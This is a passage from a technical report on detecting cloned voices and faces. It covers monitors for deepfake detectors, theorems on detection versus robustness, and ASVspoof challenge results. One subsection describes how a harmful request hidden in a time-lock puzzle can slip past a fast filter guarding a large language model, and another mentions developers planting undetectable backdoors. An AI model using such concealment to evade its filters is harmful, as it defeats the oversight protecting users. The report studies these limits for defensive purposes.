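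Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this argument in *When does a predictor know its own loss?* Let p be the detector's probability that a call is genuine, and let y be 1 if the call is genuine and 0 otherwise. The squared loss, (y − p)², is a common measure of error. If p is accurate, the average loss is p(1 − p), so every score already implies an estimate of its own error. A second model is useful only if it can improve on that estimate.

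Suppose the detector gives a group of internet calls a score of 0.9, but only 60% of them are genuine. The true average loss is then 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33.

| | Score | Error implied by the score | True average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Detector with corrected score | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

A monitor that recognises internet calls could predict an error of 0.33 and beat the detector's own estimate. But the bank could use the same knowledge to lower the score to 0.6, and the monitor would then add nothing.

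A detector is calibrated if 90% of the calls it scores at 0.9 are genuine, and likewise for every other score. It is multicalibrated if this also holds within subgroups, such as internet calls. Gollakota and colleagues proved that a second model can improve on the detector's own error estimate only if the detector is miscalibrated on some subgroup that the second model can pick out. The converse also holds, except where the score is close to 0.5, because the squared loss there is about 0.25 whatever the label. In their experiments, second models gained more when the detector was more badly miscalibrated. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies the theorem to classifiers that decline their hardest inputs, since choosing those inputs well depends on predicting the classifier's own mistakes.

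This theory fits two results. In the AASIST audit, confidence was better than every internal monitor at finding natural errors on familiar speech. Sperl and colleagues also tried to train a monitor on ordinary mistakes and failed.

### When a separate monitor still helps

The objection fails if the bank cannot change its detector. Evidently AI makes an exception for models that another company owns, which would include a detector the bank rents, and for models that regulation bars the bank from changing.

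It also fails if the monitor has information that the detector lacks. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that buys a model for reading X-rays. Because the hospital also has doctors' observations and patients' histories, it may be able to predict errors that the model's developer could not. A bank similarly knows which accounts a caller has used before. Access to the detector's activations is a weaker advantage, since a monitor with enough computing power could compute them from the audio and a copy of the detector. This access mainly helps a monitor that has to use less computing power than the detector.

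The theorem also assumes that new calls come from the same distribution as the calls used to judge the two models, but an attacker can look for calls that were rare or absent in that data. The bank could train the detector on such calls too, but this would usually make it less accurate on ordinary ones, so a separate monitor can be the better choice even if the detector could in principle learn the same thing.

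The correction in the table is also only a partial fix. With a score of 0.6, the bank knows to be careful with internet calls, but it still can't tell which 40% are fake. The watchdog objection shows that a detector could often incorporate a monitor's warnings, but the detector might still be unable to label the suspicious calls correctly.

### From alarms to correct labels

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a system that reliably detects attacks can be turned into one that labels attacked inputs correctly, although only for smaller changes to the input. The proof treats the detector and its monitor as one system, which either labels an input or raises an alarm instead.

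The guarded system is robust on a clean input x, up to distance ε, if it meets two conditions:

- It labels x itself correctly, without an alarm.
- For every altered copy within ε of x, it either gives the correct label or raises an alarm.

The first condition rules out a system that rejects everything. By the theorem, if a guarded system is robust up to ε on 90% of inputs, one can build a classifier from it that is robust up to ε/2 on at least 90% of inputs. The new classifier never raises an alarm, so it has to label every altered copy correctly.

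The new classifier handles an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, as follows:

1. Run the guarded system on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it raises an alarm, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the guarded system accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

The argument starts with a clean input x on which the guarded system is robust up to ε. The attacker then moves x by at most ε/2 to x̂.

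1. If the guarded system accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x.
2. If it raises an alarm, the search cannot come up empty. The clean original x is within ε/2 of x̂, and the guarded system accepts it.
3. The search may find some other accepted input x′ first. But x′ is within ε/2 of x̂, which is within ε/2 of x, so x′ is at most ε from x.
4. The guarded system labels every input correctly that it accepts within ε of x. The label of x′ is therefore correct too.

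An invented example, in which each call is represented by a single number, shows why the distance has to be halved. A clone is at 10, and ε is 4. The guarded system outputs "synthetic" from 8 to 11 and "genuine" from 15 upwards, and raises an alarm everywhere else. It is robust on this clone because it never outputs "genuine" within ε of it, which is the range from 6 to 14.

| Attacker moves the clone to | Guarded system | Accepted inputs within 2 | New classifier |
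|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | "synthetic" | No search needed | "synthetic" |
| 12 | Alarm | 10 to 11 ("synthetic") | "synthetic" |
| 13 | Alarm | 11 ("synthetic") and 15 ("genuine") | Either label |

At 13, the attacker has moved the clone by more than ε/2, and the search can reach an input that the guarded system never had to label correctly.

Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats every bit three times, a receiver who gets 110 knows that at least one bit was flipped. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearer of 000 and 111.

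The theorem also has a converse. Given a classifier that is robust up to ε/2, the owner can raise an alarm whenever some input within ε/2 of the one received gets a different label. If an attacker moves x by up to ε and no alarm sounds, the point halfway between x and the altered copy is within ε/2 of both, so it must have the same label as the altered copy. That label must be correct, because the classifier is robust up to ε/2 around x. However, the new system raises more false alarms, since it rejects every clean input within ε/2 of a boundary.

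If the amount of computation does not matter, spotting an attack is therefore easier than resisting it, in that models can spot changes twice as large as those they can resist.

### What the theorem implied for published monitors

The theorem makes a claim about a monitor easier to judge by converting it into a claim about a classifier, for which researchers have better benchmarks. Suppose a guarded system on CIFAR-10 is said to be robust on 90% of images when an attacker can change each colour value by 8/255. That implies a classifier with 90% accuracy against changes of 4/255. The best such classifier in Tramèr's comparison, trained without extra data, reached about 79%. The claim about the monitor therefore deserves as much doubt as a claim that classifier accuracy had suddenly jumped from 79% to 90%.

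Tramèr applied this check to 14 published monitors, three of which appear in earlier sections. The results claimed for 12 of the 14 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. The check adds the false-alarm rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate, then subtracts the total from 100%. The sum counts some inputs twice, so the designers' claims may have been even stronger than the check shows.

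| Monitor | Dataset and budget ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | At least 96% | 85% |
| NIC | ImageNet, 2/255 | At least 68% | 55% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, Euclidean length 1.0 | At least 67% | 54% |

The most likely explanation is that the tests were too easy. Most of the designers tried only fixed attacks that ignored the monitor, and others probably used weak adaptive ones. One monitor for handwritten digits supposedly withstood changes larger than the average distance between an image and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to make changes that large could replace one digit with another.

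Comparing monitors and classifiers with mathematically proven robustness avoids relying on the strength of any particular attack. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier was provably robust on 39% of images for perturbations up to 4/255, and a certified system with an alarm option was provably robust on 37% for perturbations up to 8/255. When both limits were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. These results closely match the theorem's factor of two, though Tramèr notes that the theorem is less informative for certified systems, because unlimited computing power would make robustness easier to certify.

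The same check casts doubt on the near-perfect monitor that Lapid and colleagues reported in 2024. If the monitor's reported rates at a budget of 16/255 are right, with at most 2% of attacks missed and 5% false alarms, then a CIFAR-10 classifier must exist whose accuracy at 8/255 is about 93% minus its ordinary error rate. The best classifiers in Tramèr's comparison reached 79% at the smaller budget of 4/255 and 59% at the larger budget of 10/255. Classifiers may have improved since then, but a simpler explanation for the monitor's results is that the attack used to test it was weak.

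A more recent claim is harder to dismiss. Yun and colleagues added their monitor to a CIFAR-10 classifier that was correct on 55.9% of images attacked with a budget of 8/255. Under an adaptive attack the team designed, the two together gave a correct label or an alarm on 83.1% of images. This would imply about 83% accuracy at 4/255, or roughly 78% after subtracting a 5% false-alarm rate, which is close to what classifiers had already achieved. The same monitor raised a much weaker classifier from 6.8% to 77.4%. That result deserves more suspicion because almost all of the robustness would have to come from the monitor.

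### What the theorem leaves open

The new classifier may need an enormous amount of computing. Even if each of the 8,000 numbers in a second of telephone audio could only stay the same or move one step up or down, there would be about 10^3,817 versions to check. A real search would use gradients rather than check every version, but it might miss the accepted inputs that the proof relies on. A practical monitor could therefore exist even if no practical robust classifier does.

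Tramèr doubts that computational limits explain the impressive claims. The new classifier needs no more training data than the monitor did, and a shortage of data seems to be what limits robust classifiers today. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, but that robustness generalizes poorly to new images. This evidence is not conclusive, and other researchers have constructed artificial tasks in which computation is the obstacle.

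*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) proves a related equivalence between detecting bad inputs and "mitigating" them, which means answering them correctly. For classification, a defence of either kind can be converted into the other with little extra computing, and the result sets no limit on how far the attacker can change an input. But the paper's mitigating defence may also flag an input instead of answering it, which makes the result weaker than it sounds. A detecting defence qualifies as mitigating if it returns the original model's answer along with the flag. It doesn't have to turn alarms into correct labels, which is the hard part of Tramèr's theorem.

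The theorem does not apply to monitors that use a call log either, but for a different reason. Its proof assumes that the guarded system accepts the clean original. If a fraudster has already sent 50 variants of a clone, a monitor with a call log will probably reject the unaltered clone too, because it resembles the variants. The search may then find no accepted input, in which case the alarm cannot be turned into a label.

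An extra sensor can also make an attack much easier to spot than to resist. Suppose the bank's phone app can sense a loudspeaker next to the microphone. No change to the audio will alter that reading, so the system can keep raising the alarm even if it has no way to recover the right label. Similarly, the clerk can see that the cheque was altered without knowing what it originally said. Both have evidence of the tampering itself, which a monitor limited to one audio clip cannot count on having.

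The theorem also requires a proper measure of distance. Step 3 of the proof adds two distances, which fails for some realistic attacks. An attacker who pastes a sticker onto an image can change every pixel under it but no others. Two stickers in different corners produce an image that no single sticker of the same size could, so two allowed changes do not add up to one allowed change of twice the size. The same is true of a short burst of noise in a call. If the attacker uses a new speech generator, there may be no clean original nearby.

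### Declining to judge unfamiliar calls

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved a more encouraging result in *Beyond Perturbations*, one that holds however the attacker changes an input. Their system sees a whole batch of unlabelled inputs before it decides which to judge and which to abstain on. For a bank, this would mean reviewing a day's calls together, perhaps before releasing the payments.

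The batch matters because a fraudster who finds one clone that fools the detector can send it a thousand times. Each copy may look ordinary, but a thousand calls that resemble hardly any of the bank's training examples are suspicious as a group.

The algorithm, called Rejectron, works in rounds:

1. Train a classifier h on labelled examples.
2. Look for another classifier of the same type that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many inputs in the new batch.
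3. Reject every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no such classifier remains.

The proof that few errors remain assumes that some classifier f of the chosen type is always right. It agrees with h on the training examples, because h makes no mistakes there. If h still made many mistakes on the inputs that Rejectron had not rejected, f would disagree with h wherever h was wrong, so the algorithm would have found f or something better and continued instead of stopping. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, which is why it rarely rejects new inputs of the same kind.

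With n training examples and n inputs in the batch, the error rate on the batch and the rejection rate on ordinary inputs are both at most r, with probability at least 1 − δ:

r = √((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

Here d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that classifiers of the chosen type can label in every possible way. If the detector calls a voice genuine whenever one measurement falls within some interval, d is 2. Such detectors can label any two points in all four ways, but they cannot label the outer two of three points "genuine" and the middle one "synthetic". With d = 2 and δ = 0.01, r is 7.6% for 10,000 examples and 0.9% for a million. These values hold even if the attacker knows the classifier, the training data and the algorithm.

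For a neural network, the formula guarantees almost no protection. If d were about 298,000, the number of parameters in AASIST, the bank would need about eight billion labelled calls, and a batch of the same size, to reduce r to 5%. Real performance could be much better than the bound. In a small experiment on handwritten letters, a simple version of the method trained on lower-case letters reached high accuracy on mixed batches while rejecting mostly capitals. But Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for some types of classifier, no algorithm can reduce errors and rejections faster than √(d/n), apart from a constant factor.

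Two of the other assumptions are also demanding: the correct label for any input must not change between training and use, and a perfect classifier of the chosen type must exist. If the best available classifier is wrong on a share η of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee combined errors and rejections much below √η, so an unavoidable 1% error rate could lead to about 10% errors and rejections combined. The guarantee also limits rejections only among ordinary calls, so if attackers send most of the batch, the system may reject most of it.

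The bank can't avoid waiting for a batch of calls, either, because a monitor that has to judge each live call on its own can't have this kind of guarantee. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), a follow-up study, reports that the 2020 work showed unlabelled test inputs are necessary for it.

### Resisting what nobody can spot

Resisting an attack is sometimes easier than spotting it. Gluch and Goldwasser describe earlier work in which a dishonest developer hides a backdoor that no efficient test of the model's answers can reveal. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) shows that an owner can sometimes remove the backdoor's effect without finding it. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear rule F with no constant term, and the model is right on most inputs. To find F(x), the owner picks a random r, asks the model about x + r and r, and subtracts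 the second answer from the first, since F(x + r) − F(r) = F(x). Both questions look random, so they are unlikely to trigger the backdoor.

The method works only when the correct answers have that kind of structure. The same work proves that for functions with no structure, repairing a model through its answers takes as much data as learning the task from scratch. No such simple rule connects the sound of one voice to another, so a bank could not expect the method to work on a speech detector.

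### Monitors weaker than the model they guard

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a monitor much faster than the model it guards cannot always protect it. They studied filters that check requests before passing them to a large language model. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that takes little time to lock but a long time to open. An attacker hides a harmful request in such a puzzle and disguises the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. The language model runs long enough to open the puzzle and follow the request, but the filter does not run long enough to open it and cannot even tell that the prompt contains a puzzle.

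The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter runs significantly faster than the model, and that the model is specially built to open hidden puzzles. Cryptographers generally believe that time-lock puzzles exist but have not proved it. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the specially built model is contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, such as a 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, but the proof shows only that no fast filter works for every possible model.

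A bank's speech detector does not solve puzzles, so the theorem does not imply that a low-compute monitor will fail on the phone line. It does rule out a general proof that low-compute monitors are enough. The theorem is also about filters that cannot read the model's internal state while it runs. A small monitor that reads the detector's activations can use the results of the detector's much longer computation.

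## How well do second models work in voice and face recognition?

Voice and face recognition systems routinely use two models. The recogniser compares a new sample with a stored one and decides whether both come from the same person. It often can't tell a person from a good copy of that person, so a second model, the countermeasure, decides whether the sample is genuine.

The countermeasure protects the recogniser. In this report's terms, it is a primary detector, and a monitor for it would be a third layer.

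| Model | Question about a call to the bank | What can fool it |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser | Is this the customer's voice? | A good clone |
| Countermeasure | Is this genuine speech? | A clone altered to hide its traces |
| Monitor | Has somebody altered the audio to mislead the countermeasure? | An attack on both the countermeasure and the monitor |

Public challenges test the first two layers, so they show how well a second model can protect a first one but give only indirect evidence about monitors.

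### From single models to pairs

Much of the public testing of voice countermeasures comes from a series of challenges called ASVspoof. The organisers give research teams training recordings, then score the teams' systems on attacks that are partly or wholly new. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019) describes the first two rounds, which used fakes from ten speech-synthesis and voice-conversion methods in 2015 and replayed recordings in 2017. *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) describes the 2019 round, which covered both kinds of fake and attracted 63 teams.

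The first two rounds ranked countermeasures on their own, by equal error rate. Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2018) argued in *t-DCF* that this rate does not reliably predict how well a countermeasure works with a recogniser. They proposed the tandem detection cost function, which the organisers adopted in 2019. It distinguishes three kinds of caller: the customer, another person using their own voice, and a spoof of the customer. The countermeasure and recogniser together should accept only the customer.

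*Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020) explains the calculation. For each kind of mistake, the evaluator multiplies how common the caller is, what the mistake costs and how often the pair makes it, then adds up the results. If a false acceptance costs the same for both kinds of impostor, this gives:

cost = C_miss · π_customer · P(customer rejected) + C_fa · π_other · P(other person accepted) + C_fa · π_spoof · P(spoof accepted)

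Each π is a share of calls. C_miss is the cost of rejecting a customer, and C_fa is the cost of accepting an impostor. A caller has to pass both models, so the three probabilities are:

- P(customer rejected) = 1 − (1 − m)(1 − m_r)
- P(other person accepted) = (1 − m) · f_r
- P(spoof accepted) = a · s_r

The countermeasure rejects a share m of genuine speech and accepts a share a of spoofs. The recogniser rejects a share m_r of customers, and accepts a share f_r of other people and a share s_r of spoofs.

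### Why the best countermeasure may not make the best pair

Suppose the bank's recogniser rejects 2% of customers and accepts 2% of other people and 90% of spoofs. Customers make 94.05% of calls, other people make 0.95%, and the remaining 5% are spoofs. Accepting an impostor costs ten times as much as rejecting a customer. These shares and costs come from the most recent challenge, but the error rates are invented. The bank can choose between two countermeasures, each with two thresholds.

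| Countermeasure and threshold | Genuine speech rejected | Spoofs accepted | Cost of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at its equal error rate | 4% | 4% | 0.076 |
| A, lenient | 1% | 12% | 0.084 |
| B, at its equal error rate | 5% | 5% | 0.089 |
| B, lenient | 1% | 8% | 0.066 |

Countermeasure A has the lower equal error rate, but the pair has a lower expected loss with B. Most callers are customers, so the bank does best with a lenient threshold, where B is better than A. At B's lenient threshold, the loss is 0.028 from rejecting customers, 0.002 from accepting other people and 0.036 from accepting spoofs.

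A countermeasure's value also depends on which spoofs it misses. Kinnunen and colleagues point out that missing a poor clone does little harm, because the recogniser will probably reject it anyway. For example, a recogniser might accept 90% of convincing clones but only 5% of poor ones.

| | Countermeasure C | Countermeasure D |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing clones accepted | 18% | 2% |
| Poor clones accepted | 2% | 26% |
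| All clones accepted | 10% | 14% |
| Clones that pass both models | 8.2% | 1.6% |

D misses more clones than C, but about a fifth as many get through both the countermeasure and the recogniser. The tandem formula would rank C and D wrongly if the bank applied it to all clones together, because it treats the countermeasure's and recogniser's decisions as independent. It would multiply the average share of clones each countermeasure misses by the average share the recogniser accepts, 47.5%, giving 4.8% for C and 6.7% for D. The bank could avoid this error by calculating the product separately for each kind of attack, or by counting the clones that pass both models.

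The results also depend on the assumed share of spoofs. Kinnunen and colleagues applied their measure to entries from 2015 and 2017 and found that the countermeasures differed little if spoofs were rare. In the invented example, if only one call in 10,000 were a spoof, B's lenient threshold would cost about 12 times as much in rejected customers as it saved in fraud. It would break even only if accepting a spoof cost nearly 120 times as much as rejecting a customer, and the challenge set that ratio at ten.

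### What ASVspoof 5 found

The fifth challenge was the first to include adversarial attacks. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, describe how the organisers built it:

1. One group of contributors made synthetic speech, which the organisers used to train stand-in recognisers and countermeasures.
2. A second group cloned voices, tested the clones on these stand-ins and adjusted their programs to fool them.
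3. The second group then used the adjusted programs to clone a new set of speakers for the test.
4. For some attacks, the clones also went through one or both of two adversarial filters. Malafide is designed to fool countermeasures, and Malacopula is designed to fool recognisers.

The genuine speech came from nearly 2,000 volunteers who recorded themselves on their own equipment. Seven of the 16 attacks in the final test used a filter. Some recordings also went through phone codecs or other compression.

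The table shows how well countermeasures did on their own. Teams in the open condition could use outside data and large pretrained speech networks, while those in the closed condition could not.

| Countermeasure | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| AASIST, supplied by the organisers for comparison | 29.1% |
| Best entry, closed condition | 8.6% |
| Best entry, open condition | 2.6% |

AASIST, the detector in the audit described earlier, had done well in previous rounds. The organisers trained this copy on the new data, but its error rate was still high, which shows that good results can quickly go out of date.

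A later system appears to do much better. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 0.14% on the same test, about 18 times lower than the best entry's, and a detection rate of at least 99.9% for 15 of the 16 attacks, including both filters. But the developers scored their own system on recordings the challenge had used two years earlier, so this is weaker evidence than a result on unseen data.

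The best entry in the open condition also had a serious flaw that does not show in its equal error rate. Wang and colleagues measured each system's cost at the best possible threshold and at one fixed in advance, on a scale where accepting every recording costs 1. The winner's cost was 0.075 at the best threshold and 1.0 at the fixed one. Its scores ran from 0 to 1, but the fixed threshold was about −0.64, so it accepted every fake. The third-place system had costs of 0.094 and 0.138, so it would have been far safer to use without adjustment. Rescaling the scores usually fixes this problem if the owner has suitable labelled recordings.

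For complete pairs, the challenge used a related measure, the a-DCF. It needs only one final score per call, so it works for any design and counts the spoofs that actually get through:

a-DCF = 1.58 · P(customer rejected) + 0.16 · P(other person accepted) + 0.84 · P(spoof accepted)

A system that accepts everybody scores 1. One that rejects 2% of customers and accepts 2% of other people and 5% of spoofs scores 0.077, close to the best result in the challenge.

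| System | a-DCF |
|---|---|
| Organisers' recogniser without a working countermeasure | 0.687 |
| Same recogniser with AASIST | 0.681 |
| Best entry, closed condition | 0.281 |
| Best entry, open condition | 0.076 |

Adding AASIST as a second model barely helped, so a bank can run such a model and get almost no protection from it. But the best entries removed most of the detection cost.

The results also include a case where the team with the best countermeasure did not have the best complete system. The organisers tested some teams' countermeasures with a common recogniser. In the open condition, team T23's countermeasure had the lowest tandem cost among the teams that supplied the necessary scores, but its complete system came sixth.

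Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) evaluated the 53 teams' entries more fully in *ASVspoof 5* and report that performance dropped under adversarial attacks and under compression by neural networks.

### Two tasks on one shared network

Many voice systems use one large pretrained network for the recogniser and another for the countermeasure, which takes a lot of memory. A single network trained for both tasks is smaller but often less accurate, because the recogniser should give a customer and a perfect clone of their voice similar scores, while the countermeasure should tell them apart.

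Farhadipour, Madikeri and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning*, tried a compromise in which both tasks use the same frozen speech network of about 600 million parameters. Each task has its own prompts, short lists of learned numbers that the network processes alongside the audio at each of its 24 layers. The prompts steer the network towards the features the task needs. Each task also has its own small output network. Only about 7 million parameters need training.

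The system converts each output into a number between 0 and 1 and multiplies the two. A clone that closely matches the customer's voice still gets a low final score if the countermeasure gives it a low probability of being genuine.

The team compared three designs on SpoofCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech and clones.

| Design | Trained parameters | Countermeasure's equal error rate | a-DCF |
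|---|---|---|---|
| One network trained for both tasks | 31 million | 49.6% | 0.230 |
| Two separate large networks | 320 million | 0.16% | 0.047 |
| Shared frozen network with prompts | 7 million | 0.03% | 0.038 |

Without the prompts, the shared network did much worse, with its a-DCF rising to 0.086. The design saves memory more than time, because the audio must still pass through the network twice, once with each set of prompts.

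On ASVspoof 5, the system scored an a-DCF of 0.092, which would have placed second in the open condition. Farhadipour and colleagues stress that they used only the supplied data and beat every entry in the closed condition, but their speech network had already been trained on 4.5 million hours of other speech, which the closed condition did not allow. They also trained the system on all seven types of phone compression used in the test, so the result does not show how well it would work with phone compression it was not trained on.

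Their error rates for individual attacks show the effect of the adversarial filters. Each row compares the same kind of clone with and without a filter.

| Clone | Filter | Error rate without filter | Error rate with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-speech (ZMM-TTS) | Malafide | 0.76% | 3.48% |
| Voice conversion (in-house) | Malacopula | 0.88% | 4.16% |
| Text-to-speech (ToucanTTS variant) | Malacopula | 1.49% | 4.97% |
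| Voice conversion (DiffVC) | Malacopula | 1.61% | 4.16% |

The filters multiplied the countermeasure's error rate by about 2.6 to 4.7. Malacopula had this effect even though it was designed to fool recognisers, so an attack on one model can also weaken the other. The highest error rate, 7.74%, came from unfiltered speech generated by YourTTS, a text-to-speech program. A bank therefore can't focus on adversarial attacks and assume that its countermeasure will catch ordinary clones.

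*Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) describes a different design with a similar problem. A single model sorts calls into customers, other people and spoofs, and six of the seven filtered attacks were among those it separated least well from the other two classes.

### Joint systems on unfamiliar data

Joint systems also do much worse on data unlike their training data. WildSpoof, a separate challenge, scored entries on several collections of speech, and the *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2025) again requires a system to accept only the real customer. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026) describes an entry trained on SpoofCeleb. The entry's a-DCF was 0.0375 on SpoofCeleb's test data but 0.40 on ASVspoof 5 and 0.32 on another outside collection.

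Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of ASV and CM tasks*, trained the combination of an existing recogniser and countermeasure to reduce the a-DCF directly, which is sensible because the system learns to avoid the most serious mistakes. Their entry scored 0.0515 on the data used for interim rankings but 0.2163, about four times worse, on new data in the final test. A bank should therefore assume that a joint system's published score is optimistic until someone has tested the system on the bank's own calls.

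### Replay through real loudspeakers

In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) measured how much replaying a cloned voice helps a fraudster disguise it. They played genuine and synthetic speech aloud and re-recorded it, using 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. The recordings total 132.5 hours and cover six languages and four speech generators.

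All six public detectors they tested did worse on the replayed recordings. They then retrained the best design, W2V2-AASIST, on five datasets. The equal error rate of even the best version rose from 4.7% on the original audio to 18.2% after replay. The table shows how often this version gave the correct label. The last column is for a detector whose training data included simulated replays.

| Speech | Original | Replayed | Replayed, after retraining |
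|---|---|---|---|
| Bark (synthetic) | 82.6% | 40.7% | 56.9% |
| VITS (synthetic) | 82.2% | 53.4% | 65.8% |
| XTTS v1.1 (synthetic) | 100% | 66.3% | 76.2% |
| XTTS v2 (synthetic) | 100% | 59.4% | 73.6% |
| Genuine | 98.3% | 97.7% | 98.6% |

Replay made many fakes pass as genuine but hardly changed how detectors classified genuine speech. Müller and colleagues think replay removes the faint traces of synthesis that detectors look for. Mixing artificial noise into the original recordings changed accuracy by at most about three percentage points, so added noise was not the main cause.

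To simulate replays, the team measured how each room and set of equipment changes a sound, then applied the same changes to the training data. This cut the equal error rate after replay to about 11%. In practice the gain could be smaller, since the measurements came from the same collection as the test recordings, and a bank cannot measure a fraudster's room in advance.

Other versions made the opposite mistake and tended to label all the replayed speech synthetic. They were trained on older datasets, some of which have poorer sound quality in their fakes than in their genuine recordings. A detector can learn from such data to treat poor quality as a sign of a fake. On a phone line, it would reject customers with bad connections.

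The stable result for genuine speech also gives a bank limited reassurance, because the study counts any human voice as genuine, even a replayed recording. A fraudster could secretly record a customer and play the recording to the bank. The deepfake detector would correctly label the voice human, and the recogniser would probably accept it. The bank would need another check to detect loudspeaker playback, the task tested in the 2017 challenge.

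### Faces, masks and injected video

Face recognition has the same two-layer structure. In a presentation attack, the attacker holds up an object such as a mask, a printed photo or a phone playing a video to the camera. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a video file or live deepfake directly into the software. The difference is similar to playing a cloned voice through a loudspeaker versus sending it digitally over the line. An injected video has no paper edges or screen reflections, so a countermeasure that looks for those will find nothing.

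Digitally delivered fakes can be costly even when no face recogniser is involved. Kamel and colleagues mention a 2024 case in which an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a live video call with deepfakes of several executives.

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test and report on countermeasures against presentation attacks. It uses two main error rates:

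- **Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER):** the share of attacks of one type that the countermeasure labels genuine.
- **Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER):** the share of genuine presentations that it labels attacks.

The first rate applies to each type of attack separately. Suppose a countermeasure misses 1% of printed photos, 2% of phone screens and 30% of masks. If the test has equal numbers of each, the average is 11%, but an attacker who can get a mask will succeed 30% of the time. The worst result is more informative than the average. For voices, the countermeasure built by Farhadipour and colleagues had an overall equal error rate of 3.60% on ASVspoof 5, but more than twice that on the hardest attack.

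A mask that works 2% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 150 times in a row, so even 150 failed attempts do not rule out such a mask.

Independent tests suggest that it is difficult to catch every type of attack. In 2023, NIST published an evaluation of face countermeasures that work purely in software, without special cameras. Some caught two or three types of presentation attack well, but none caught every type. Even a product that did well in that evaluation could fail against injected video, because ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks made in front of the sensor. A bank that checks faces through an app needs separate evidence for presentation attacks and for injected video.

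### What carries over to monitors

In many of the monitor studies described earlier, the designers chose their own data, attacks and threshold. In ASVspoof 5, every team faced the same attacks, and the organisers calculated the results. Teams could make up to four submissions a day during development but only one for the final ranking, which limited how far they could tune a system to the test. A similar challenge for monitors would make them much easier to compare, especially if it also scored them at a threshold fixed in advance.

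The tandem cost also adapts well. For a bank's detector and monitor, the three kinds of caller become a customer, an ordinary fake and a fake altered to fool the detector:

cost = C_miss · π_customer · P(customer stopped) + C_fa · π_fake · P(ordinary fake accepted) + C_fa · π_attacked · P(attacked fake accepted)

Testing the detector and monitor together would show whether the monitor stops enough attacks to justify inconveniencing customers. It would also give credit for attacks that the detector resists without help. But the evaluator would have to count the attacked fakes that pass both models, rather than multiply the models' separate error rates, because an attacker who targets both will look for inputs on which both fail.

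The error rates carry over less well because the attacks are fixed. In *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, Uddin, Farooq and Malik (2025) tested twelve voice detectors on five datasets with a set list of attacks, including added noise, pitch changes and PGD. For the six detectors that read raw audio, PGD cut the average AUROC from 0.75 to 0.09. Training four of the stronger detectors on attacked audio brought the average back up to 0.76 for those that read raw audio and 0.83 for those that read spectrograms, which are images of sound. These results are useful evidence about the attacks tested, but nobody designed a new attack against the retrained detectors.

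The choice of data also matters in this comparison. On ASVspoof 5, one of the two datasets left out of training, the average AUROC before any attack was only 0.58 for detectors that use raw audio and 0.62 for those that use spectrograms, not much better than guessing. Uddin and colleagues nevertheless write that the detectors generalise well to both datasets.

ASVspoof 5 was more demanding because contributors tuned their attacks to fool countermeasures. However, they did this tuning on the organisers' stand-in models, and the recordings did not change once teams entered. The results therefore show how well a system resists attacks made for other models, but not how well it would resist an attacker who studied it and tried again, as in the joint attacks that defeated many monitors. Kamel and colleagues conclude that existing voice countermeasures are largely reactive and that adaptive attacks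 can bypass them.

A competition for monitors would therefore need a second round, in which attackers receive the submitted systems and try to fool the detector and its monitor at once. The organisers would have to check that each altered voice clone still sounds like the customer, and pay or rank the attackers so they have a reason to keep trying after a first failure.

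## How should the two models be combined, and who checks the monitor?

For each call, the bank has to combine the detector's and the monitor's outputs into one decision. The rule it chooses affects how much fraud gets through, how many customers it rejects and how long callers wait.

### Rules for joining two verdicts

Suppose the detector misses 10% of attacked clones and rejects 2% of customers. The monitor misses 39% of attacked clones and flags 5% of customers. The monitor's rates are close to those in the AASIST audit, and the detector's are invented. So is the human agent, who recognises 80% of the attacked clones they review and wrongly turns away 10% of the customers. If the models' mistakes are independent, the main rules give these results:

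| Rule | Attacks accepted | Customers rejected | Customers sent to an agent | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 10% | 2% | None | One model |
| Reject if either model objects | 3.9% | 6.9% | None | The slower model, if both run at once |
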